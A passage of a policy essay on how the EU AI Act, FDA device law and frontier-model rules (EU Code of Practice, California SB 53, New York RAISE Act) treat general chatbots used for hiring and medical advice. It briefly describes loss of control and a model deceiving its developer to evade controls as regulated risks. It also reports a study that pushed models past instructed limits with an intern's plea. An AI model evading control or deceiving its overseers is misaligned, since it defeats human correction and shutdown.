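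A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other material contradicts it. A provider's terms of service might forbid ranking job applicants, while its website shows a personnel manager who "finds the right candidate in seconds". The Commission would ignore that clause. Any limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's documents.

The provider of a general assistant can therefore either accept the high-risk duties or exclude the high-risk uses everywhere. If it excludes them, it may lose customers, since personnel departments buy assistants too. Even so, CEE Legal Matters reported before the draft guidelines appeared that some providers were already adding such restrictions to their licences, and that experienced customers were comparing usage policies when they negotiated. *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026),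 a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises companies to consider carefully how they describe a system's purpose. As with hospital codes, providers will probably respond partly by improving the wording of their descriptions.

Paragraph 12 does not cover a provider that forbids CV screening in general but allows it for a few valuable clients. Either the whole assistant or only the version those clients use might become high-risk. CEE Legal Matters suggests treating the two versions as separate systems because they have different purposes. That seems fairer to the other customers, who would otherwise take on duties because of another customer's contract.

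### Whose intention counts?

In a newsletter on AI regulation, Adam Leon Smith (2026) puts his reading of paragraph 12 in the title, *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*. "By default" fits the text well, because a provider can avoid this result by excluding the high-risk uses. "All" may go too far, because the Commission's reference to feasible and foreseeable uses suggests that an assistant that only writes text would not count as intended for running a power station. But the words "in particular" leave some doubt, since they introduce the clearest case rather than set a limit.

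DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) argues that users define a general assistant's intended purpose by choosing what to do with it. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines the intended purpose as the use intended by the provider. It better describes what happens under Article 25, which can turn a user into a provider. DLA Piper also says that paragraph 12 effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The two statements are compatible only if the presumption covers assistants whose providers have not excluded high-risk uses, and the user's choice matters only for the rest.

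Business software companies want the Commission to change paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines. Their lobby group, BSA, argued in its July reply, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), that the draft would "effectively eliminate" general-purpose systems as a category. BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), published in September, says that the Commission has replaced a test of purpose with a test of capability, and that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. That last claim overstates the requirement, because paragraph 12 requires documents that consistently exclude such uses, not software that makes them impossible.

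BSA's first point has better support, some of it from a law adopted after the draft came out. That law's ban on nudification apps covers systems intended to make such images. A separate condition covers systems that foreseeably make them and lack adequate safeguards. Lawmakers would have had little need for the separate condition if the intended purpose already included foreseeable uses. The Commission's draft also says that "reasonably foreseeable misuse" falls outside the intended purpose by definition.

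The Commission still has a reasonable answer. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes what the provider says in its sales material, and advertising an assistant for any office task ordinarily includes hiring. CEE Legal Matters also points to an article of the Act on how authorities should cooperate over general-purpose systems that can serve "at least one purpose that is classified as high-risk". That article would be odd if these systems could never be high-risk.

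BSA's proposed remedies are less convincing than its objection. In July it asked the Commission not to treat a system as high-risk if its provider clearly presents it as not specifically designed for high-risk uses. Nearly every provider of an AI assistant could truthfully say that and still sell to personnel departments. In September BSA asked the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. The sentence before it, which accounts for most of the rule's effect, would remain. The deletion might even widen the rule by removing the only hint that the rule is limited to plausible uses.

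Paragraph 12 therefore seems sound for an assistant marketed for work in general, but weaker for one whose provider says little more than "ask me anything". The guidelines are a draft, so the wording may still change.

### A manager asks an assistant to rank forty applicants

The manager from the first section pastes forty CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five. If the provider's documents do not exclude hiring, the chatbot is a high-risk system under paragraph 12, and the provider must keep the risk file. The employer is only a deployer, with lighter duties.

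If the documents do exclude hiring, responsibility can move to the employer. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider, even if the system is general-purpose. A firm with twelve employees might then have to write the risk file and the technical file, and describe the design of a chatbot it has only used through a web browser.

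Article 25(1)(c) cannot apply to a chatbot that is already high-risk. Which of the two outcomes applies therefore depends largely on a few sentences in the provider's documents. This helps explain why software companies are lobbying over one paragraph of non-binding guidance.

Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must cooperate with the new one, in this case the employer, by supplying sufficient documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving it technical access for testing. The Omnibus also added fines for providers that fail to do so. But a provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A provider could use much the same sentence to keep its chatbot off the list and to end its duty to help. The employer would then have the full duties of a provider but no right under this article to the information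 it needs to fulfil them.

One argument for the exemption is that a company that has forbidden a use should not have to support customers who ignore the ban, and opening its files to each of them could be a heavy burden. The exemption will probably also discourage employers who know the rule from using such a chatbot for hiring.

The duties are clearer if the employer buys a ranking product that a software company has built on somebody else's model. The software company is the provider from the start, because it sells the product for hiring. It must have a written agreement with the model's supplier covering the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from this requirement unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

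### Does a prompt change the purpose?

Nobody has settled whether a manager who types one request into a chatbot has changed its intended purpose. BSA says that any high-risk use of a general-purpose system by a customer changes the system's intended purpose, which would keep BSA's members from being responsible for that use. The text of the Act also supports a narrower view, because a system's intended purpose comes from its provider's documents and the manager has written none. On that view, one request would be misuse, while a company procedure telling recruiters to rank every applicant with the chatbot might change its purpose.

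The narrower view protects small employers from becoming providers by accident. But if the chatbot's provider has excluded hiring and the employer has not changed the purpose, nobody is the provider of a high-risk system. Nobody then has to write a risk file, even though the forty applicants go through the same ranking.

Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry quoted by CEE Legal Matters, calls the provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realising it. The fine for neglecting a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Another lawyer says companies are trying to control their employees' use of AI through policies and training. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, has asked the Commission to specify when a deployer takes on a provider's responsibilities, according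 to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should matter more to the manager than those on classification.

### What can officials see if nobody declares the use?

If the employer has become a provider, it should register its ranking system in the EU database, but it will not do so if it does not know it is a provider. An inspector who reads the chatbot's documents will find a ban on using it for hiring and no sign that anybody has ignored the ban. As with the missing audits in New York, an outsider who finds no entry cannot tell whether no employer ranks applicants this way or none has declared it.

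A rejected applicant might discover the ranking by asking the employer for her personal data, a right she has under European data protection law. CEE Legal Matters describes this as a realistic way for a case to start. But she would first have to wonder whether a chatbot was involved, and the manager may have closed the conversation months earlier without saving it.

Officials would know more if the chatbot were classified as high-risk, though they would still know little about this employer. The provider's file would describe how well the chatbot ranks applicants in general and what could go wrong. It would not show that a particular firm in Lyon relied on the chatbot to fill a post in March. The Act requires public authorities to register their use of most Annex III systems, but private employers generally do not have to.

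Assistants already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, in December 2027, will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The Commission's draft gives August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption, but the Omnibus, which lawmakers adopted later, ties it to the date when the duties begin. If officials count a new model as a significant change, the exemption may not last long, because providers often replace the models inside their assistants.

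### The separate rules for models

The Act also has rules for general-purpose models that do not depend on Annex III. According to European Parliament Research, the Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models, but the Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations.

Article 53 sets the basic duties. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

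Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

The Act uses computing power as a stand-in for capability when deciding which models belong in this class. Article 51, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. With 15 trillion tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations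 and fall below the threshold, while one with 400 billion would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ and exceed it.

A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risks. Its provider must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks if its capabilities justify it, and can change the threshold without a new law.

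For a regulator, this test has a clear advantage over one based on intended purpose, because a provider cannot remove its model from the class by rewriting an advertisement, and the duties apply whether people use the model to write poems or to rank applicants. But providers still count the computing power themselves. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups say that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

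The rules for models also took effect in August 2025, earlier than those for high-risk systems, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. In November 2026 Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. Officials could ask without first placing the incidents in one of Annex III's eight areas.

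### Who supervises the assistant?

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus also made the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model. Recital 31 extends this to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same corporate group, so a developer cannot change its supervisor by putting the system in a subsidiary. National authorities still supervise some of these systems, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and some that police forces, border authorities and banks provide. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

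The AI Office's role covers deployers only if they belong to the provider's own group. An ordinary employer therefore remains under its national authority, even when it uses an assistant that the AI Office supervises. For the ranking of applicants, the division looks like this:

| How the employer ranks applicants | Who is the provider of the ranking system | Who supervises that provider |
|---|---|---|
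| With an assistant built on its maker's own model, whose documents do not exclude hiring | The assistant's maker, under paragraph 12 | The AI Office |
| With the same assistant, but its documents exclude hiring | The employer, if it has changed the purpose | A national authority |
| With a product that a software company built on another company's model | The software company | A national authority |

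It makes sense to put the large assistants under one office, because the same assistant is on sale in every member state and 27 authorities could reach different conclusions about it. The AI Office can also inspect the model and the assistant together, enter the company's premises and order it to keep data.

The drawback is that one ranking can involve two supervisors. If a national authority investigating an employer comes to suspect that the assistant's maker has broken the Act, it must send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, by which time the employer will probably have filled the post.

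The rules for models ensure some records for the most capable general-purpose models, however people use them. They also give a software company information it needs for its own risk file. But the systemic-risk duties concern large-scale dangers, such as help with serious cyberattacks, and a provider could fulfil them without testing whether its model ranks women below equally qualified men. The forty applicants would need that test, and somebody would normally carry it out because of Annex III.

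Smaller models are the easiest to use without leaving a record. An employer could download a free, open-source model below the threshold and run it on an office computer to rank applicants. The employer would then be the provider of a high-risk system it had put together itself. The model's developer would not see the CVs, and the employer would not have an assistant's usage policy to alert it that it had taken on a provider's duties.

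## What happens when a general chatbot gives medical advice?

Like the EU's AI Act, US law on medical devices starts from the maker's intention, but US officials may look for evidence of that intention beyond the maker's documents. A product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long applied this definition to software. Depending on the risk, device makers may have to give the FDA evidence before selling a device, and they must report deaths and serious injuries afterwards. Makers of software outside the definition have neither duty.

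The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an article by two Harvard students, describes the evidence the FDA may use to establish a company's intent, including advertising, the product's design, how the company distributes it, and what the company knows about how customers actually use it. For example, if a company sold a lamp for "relaxation" but packed it with a treatment schedule for psoriasis, the schedule would be evidence that the company intended the lamp to treat psoriasis.

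### The exclusion for clinicians' software

In 2016 Congress took some software that helps clinicians make decisions out of the definition. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's non-binding guidance on this exclusion, a program must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace. A single blood sugar result is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a sensor is a pattern.
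2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

A program that reads an asthma patient's record and lists the approved treatments for the doctor can meet all four criteria. A program that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours cannot meet them, because the doctor would have too little time to check the prediction.

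The third criterion covers only recommendations to professionals. If the asthma program showed the same list to the patient, the FDA would consider it a device. The distinction makes sense because a doctor is more likely to spot a bad suggestion, but a chatbot's provider often doesn't know whether the user is a doctor or a patient.

### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and on "general wellness" products, such as fitness trackers. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compare the old and new texts in detail in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, and call it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment.

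The most important change to the decision-support guidance concerns software that gives a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the 2022 version, such software was a device. Under the new version, it still fails the third criterion, but if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion.

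The FDA treats some risk scores the same way. Its example is a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The program no longer qualifies if it also uses genetic data of unproven relevance, or if it predicts an event within 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that nobody knows how far ahead a program must predict to qualify. Under the new text, the FDA also accepts a more general explanation of how the software works. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January and kept these changes.

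There was a case for loosening the rules, since patients gain little from a rule that pushes a developer to list two poor treatments alongside one sensible one. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's briefing, also reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought some of its conditions had no basis in the statute.

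Enforcement discretion, however, makes it harder to find out which programs are in use. A program covered by it is still legally a device, but its maker does not have to tell the FDA that it exists, whereas a provider that claims an exemption under the AI Act must at least register. An advantage of enforcement discretion is that the FDA can withdraw it without waiting for Congress.

The wellness guidance changed more. The FDA had earlier warned WHOOP that its wristband could not be a wellness product because estimating blood pressure was "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease. The agency may now accept a non-invasive sensor that estimates blood pressure or blood sugar, provided the maker intends the readings only for wellness, makes no disease claims and does not guide treatment. The maker may suggest that a user see a doctor but may not describe the reading as abnormal. Gonzalez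 and Newberger expect this to confuse people. A user could type the reading into a chatbot and get the explanation that the maker had to leave out.

### Can instructions keep a chatbot outside the definition?

A provider might try to keep a chatbot outside the device definition by telling it what not to say. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this on the May and October 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. Both models are now several generations old, so the results don't show how often a current chatbot would produce device-like output.

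The researchers told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device. It therefore had to support a professional's judgement without replacing it, and to avoid specific directives, especially in emergencies. They then asked for advice on preventive care, followed by advice on one of five emergencies (cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose). Finally, they sent a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran each scenario five times, giving 25 answers per model to each kind of request. In a second round, they added 48 examples of acceptable and unacceptable output, copied from the FDA's guidance.

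The table gives the share of answers that contained device-like advice, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment.

| Request | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care, either round | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency, either round | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, rules only | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, rules and 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The zeros for preventive care refer to final answers. In four cases, Llama 3 first gave device-like advice, then quickly replaced it with a refusal. The examples did not reduce device-like advice in response to the emergency requests, and after the intern's plea, Llama 3 gave such advice more often with the examples than without them. With only 25 answers in each cell, that increase could be partly due to chance, but the main result, that instructions did not keep either model within the limits, is too large for chance to explain.

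Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with one of their own examples, in which Llama 3's suggestions for an opioid overdose included aspirin, which does not treat one. GPT-4 advised calling an ambulance, starting resuscitation and giving naloxone, the standard antidote, which is what a bystander should do. That advice was also device-like, so a model that had obeyed its instructions would have been less useful to the person who had overdosed.

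The study therefore measured whether answers crossed a legal line, not whether they did harm. A better model might well cross that line more often, because a confident, correct diagnosis is as specific as a wrong one. *Unregulated large language models* suggests that the FDA may need a way to authorise general decision support without tying it to one disease, but acknowledges that nobody knows the best way to test such a broad product.

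*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (Fraser, 2026), a sceptical essay on AI in medicine, cites a test of 31 language models on 100 real questions that family doctors had sent to specialists. The models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22% of cases. Ten human experts gave safer but less complete answers than the average model.

For *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) searched app stores in November 2024 and found a range of health products built on language models, none of which was approved as a medical device in the EU or the United States. One app, Health Tracker: BP Monitor, had an estimated five million downloads and a GPT-4 chat function called "AI Doctor". A reviewer typed that she had just come off a long flight and had chest pain, nausea, anxiety and shortness of breath. The app suggested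 jet lag and recommended rest, water and light exercise. Those symptoms can mean a blood clot in the lung, for which she would need an ambulance.

When first opened, the app displayed a notice that it was no substitute for professional medical advice. Freyer and colleagues still consider it a medical device because its stated purpose was medical. This is the easy case, because the product is presented as a doctor.

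### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health is a harder case. OpenAI announced it on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA published its new guidance. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space in ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps, then ask how their cholesterol is changing or get help with a test result before seeing a doctor. OpenAI states that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment."

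The January decision-support guidance does not settle whether that sentence is enough, because the exclusion for decision support applies only to software for professionals, and ChatGPT Health is for the public. OpenAI therefore needs the product to fall outside the basic definition of a device, or within one of the FDA's policies of leaving low-risk products alone.

The students who wrote the Petrie-Flom Center's article argue that it is a device. OpenAI knows that people use ChatGPT to diagnose themselves, and it estimates that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If the company builds a health product without barriers against diagnosis, the students say, their absence is part of the design, and design is evidence of intention. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) similarly argues that the law should treat chatbots that act as therapists as medical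 devices because of what they do, and it points to documented harms, including suicides.

Relying on known use is a problem because it would cover far more than ChatGPT Health. People asked ordinary ChatGPT about their symptoms long before January, and they ask search engines too. By that reasoning, almost any general source of answers could become a medical device once enough sick people used it.

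OpenAI's account of the design is better evidence. The company says physicians helped shape how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician, and that it tests whether the model does this appropriately. Deciding how urgently someone with chest pain needs a doctor is close to what a triage nurse does. OpenAI could argue that sending people to a doctor is the opposite of diagnosing them, and the FDA has not publicly settled the question.

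The article goes too far when it denies that OpenAI has any legitimate commitment to users' safety and privacy. The company says that it stores health conversations separately with extra encryption, and that more than 260 physicians have commented on the model's answers over 600,000 times. Critics can fairly reply that OpenAI chose these measures itself and may drop them.

The case against regulation is that it could cut people off from useful information. A woman who cannot see a doctor until March may learn from a chatbot tonight that her blood test is nothing to worry about, or that she should not wait. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, covers such devices in general. It warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to beneficial tools and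 discourage investment, so it is not an argument for having no rules.

At launch, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The company gave no reason, so this does not prove that stricter rules keep products away.

Meanwhile, a nonprofit has drawn attention to the risk. According to eMarketer's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*, the patient-safety organisation ECRI put the misuse of AI chatbots at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2026. However, the list does not oblige chatbot providers to record anything.

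### What the FDA has done since

The FDA does not appear to have taken public action on ChatGPT Health itself. On 18 August 2026 it announced a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content (FDA, 2026). In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions in it, on subjects from risk assessment to AI agents. The discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), it also leaves open whether its ideas would fit the FDA's existing legal powers.

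One idea in the paper is to assess a device's risk on two scales: how independently it acts, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A chatbot that explains a cholesterol result would score low on independence, while a system that orders drugs by itself would score high on both scales. This would let the FDA distinguish between products without a separate category for every disease.

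Another idea is for the developer of a general model to file information about it with the FDA, which the agency could use when reviewing devices built on that model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device's maker would still have to show its own product is safe and effective.

RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that more than 500 comments arrived, and the advice conflicted. Groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety of these devices, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). They argue that the tools' makers are best placed to evaluate them. The Chamber asked the FDA not to extend the word "device" to software outside the legal definition.

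The Chamber's request concerns the most important question for general chatbots, which is whether they count as medical devices. The FDA's discussion paper is about regulating generative AI that is already a medical device, so any rules that follow would not apply to a chatbot whose provider has successfully disclaimed any medical purpose. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Meanwhile, hundreds of millions of people were getting health information from products outside the category the FDA was asking how to regulate.

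### A language model with a certificate

Europe has at least one such product, Prof. Valmed, a decision-support tool that uses a ChatGPT model to search a curated database of medical guidelines and published research. Fraser writes that in 2025 it became the first large language model with a CE mark as a class IIb (moderate-risk) device. A device needs a CE mark to be sold in the EU.

To get there, its maker had to state a medical purpose and accept the resulting duties. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* explains that the EU's device regulation requires a maker to define, estimate, reduce and monitor risks to safety and performance. This is difficult for a model that can do many things. After launch, the maker must also report serious incidents to the authorities.

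OpenAI's main test of ChatGPT Health is HealthBench, which it designed with physicians. No outside body had to accept the results before the launch. If the chatbot told a passenger with a clot in her lung that she had jet lag, device law would require OpenAI to report the case only if the product were a device.

Certification does not show that Prof. Valmed gives better answers. In one study that Fraser cites, it did no better than a general language model at suggesting rare diagnoses in rheumatology. The test was narrow, and a tool restricted to published guidelines may be at a disadvantage with rare diseases. Still, a hospital that bought the certified product would be paying partly for documentation and for someone accountable for mistakes.

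The evidence behind authorised devices is often thin in the United States as well. Fraser cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 24% had no study of clinical performance, and only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports that, by a later count, researchers had tested whether devices improved patients' health for only three of 1,357. Many makers need to show only that their device is substantially equivalent to an older one, so gaps in the evidence for the older device can carry over to the new one.

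Even so, researchers could find these gaps because the FDA publishes a list of the devices it has authorised. They could also compare that list with recall records, and Fraser reports that devices authorised without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. Nobody can do the same calculation for general chatbots, which are not on the list and have no recalls to count.

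## Which risks are named in the rules for the most capable models?

Rules for the most capable models list harms, or the capabilities that could cause them, and require the developer to check for each one, largely regardless of the product's stated use. Officials can therefore learn about dangers that would not appear in any list of uses, though they may still learn nothing about a harm that the drafters left out.

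### Four risks and a search for others

The EU's list is in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Every signatory with such a model must assess four "specified" risks:

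- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes an attack or accident more likely or more damaging, for example by making a weapon much easier to build
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

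For each risk, the signatory describes how the harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and plans safeguards for each tier. It reports the results to the AI Office before the model goes on sale.

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks. It starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, risks to privacy and economic security, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images made without consent. The signatory lists the risks its model could pose, examines their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a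 significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model.

The first of these conditions probably excludes the most risks. Suppose a model ranks women below equally qualified men. A much weaker model might do the same, so the provider can argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. An official could reply that far more employers use the advanced model, but the Code treats a model's reach only as a contributing factor. As with the exemptions from Annex III, the provider judges first. It must keep track of its key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, so there should be at least some record of a decision to leave discrimination out.

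### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Discrimination was originally one of the risks that every signatory had to assess. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named six, including "large-scale discrimination" and the use of models to automate AI research. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight and kept the other five. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to an optional list.

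| Version | Compulsory risks | Discrimination | Privacy and abusive sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Six | Compulsory | Privacy optional, images an open question |
| December 2024 | Five | Compulsory | Providers had to consider them |
| March 2025 | Four | Optional | Optional |
| July 2025 (final) | Four | An example to draw on in the search for other risks | The same |

The December draft described almost exactly the case of the job applicants. Its examples of large-scale illegal discrimination were the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, and a model passing on discriminatory patterns to many products built on it. The draft would have required the developer of the model inside a CV-ranking tool to look for discrimination in the model itself. Much of that work now falls to the company that sells the tool under the final Code, and that company's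 duties under the Act don't begin until December 2027.

Legislators who had negotiated the AI Act objected to the March draft. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, that making assessment of these risks voluntary "was never the intention". They called it "dangerous" and "undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law through a code of practice. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from campaign groups, objected to how the draft treated child sexual abuse material, intimate images and fundamental rights. CAIDP, a policy group that had taken part in three of the four working groups, complained that assessing discrimination and privacy violations had become optional.

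The critics' best legal argument comes from the text of the Act. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights, and that recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination. CDT argues that the Code's drafters read the Act too narrowly by requiring a cause-and-effect relationship.

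The drafters relied on another part of the same definition. *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, a critical article in Tech Policy Press, reconstructs their argument as being that human rights risks do not mainly stem from the "high-impact capabilities" of powerful models. The chairs confirmed the general principle in a statement published with the final Code, writing that the "core component" of systemic risk is that it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that basis, they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

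There is also a practical case for a short list. The December draft's criteria for choosing risks included whether a model's provider could meaningfully assess the risk and whether anyone had shown how to do so. A company that builds a help desk on another company's model can't be expected to test whether the model could help design a nerve agent, so the model's developer has to. Discrimination in hiring depends more on the job, the applicants and the employer's instructions, which the company selling the hiring tool knows more about than the model's developer does.

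However, the drafters had applied those criteria in December and kept discrimination on the list. The opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions 336 submissions on the previous version but does not explain why discrimination was removed. The capability argument also does not separate the risks cleanly, since people can run a manipulation campaign with a fairly weak model too. The drafters' reading of the Act is defensible, but it did not require them to remove discrimination. The final Code partly met the critics' demands, because signatories must at least draw on these examples when they look for other risks.

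### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a narrower list. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

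- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- it evades the control of its developer or user

The law separately defines the incidents that developers must report. A "critical safety incident" is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, or death or injury caused by a loss of control or by tampering with or stealing a model's internal parameters. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people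 are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of the same four kinds or through conduct by the model that would be a serious crime. Reportable incidents included the theft of a model and the failure of its safety controls, if they gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended version largely adopts California's definitions, including the 50-person threshold, but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

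The EU Code requires reports of many more incidents than either state does. Suppose the passenger with the possible blood clot from the previous section had asked a chatbot built on a signatory's model and died after following its advice. The signatory would have to report the death to the AI Office within ten days of learning that its model was involved, even if it only suspected with reasonable likelihood that the model had led to it. California would probably not require a report, because no one had lost control of the model and only one person had died.

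The Code's reporting rule also covers more than its four listed risks. If a signatory's model leads to an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, the signatory has 15 days to report it. A provider could therefore have to report illegal discrimination that it had never tested for. It would have to find out first, and the developer of a model inside somebody else's hiring tool seldom sees who gets the job. The Code tells signatories to check media reports, research papers and incident databases, but a rejected applicant is unlikely to appear in any of them.

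### Ten million lost refunds

If an assistant with 100 million users wrongly told one in ten of them that they couldn't claim a $120 tax refund, those users would lose $1.2 billion in total, which is more than California's threshold for property damage. But the losses would be spread across ten million separate conversations, and the law counts only losses from a single incident. A lawyer might argue that one faulty update to the model was the incident. The losses still wouldn't qualify, because the model would only have given bad advice, not helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded control.

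The EU Code would probably not cover the loss either. A provider could identify it as a risk to economic security, but would then have to conclude that the risk was specific to advanced capabilities, and older models also get tax questions wrong, probably more often. The reporting rule covers serious harm to property, and a $120 loss is not serious for most people. The Code allows a provider to combine several similar incidents in one report, but only if each is serious in itself.

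Lawmakers had a good reason to set a high threshold. If providers had to report every wrong answer, officials would have too many reports to read, and a tax or consumer authority is better placed to deal with lost refunds. Unlike statisticians who put rare cases under "other", these lawmakers named the rare disasters and left out the common, small losses, which is the right choice for rules about catastrophes. But each user would see at most one missing refund, and the provider may be the only party that could add them up. None of the three sets of rules clearly requires it to do so.

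### OpenAI removes persuasion

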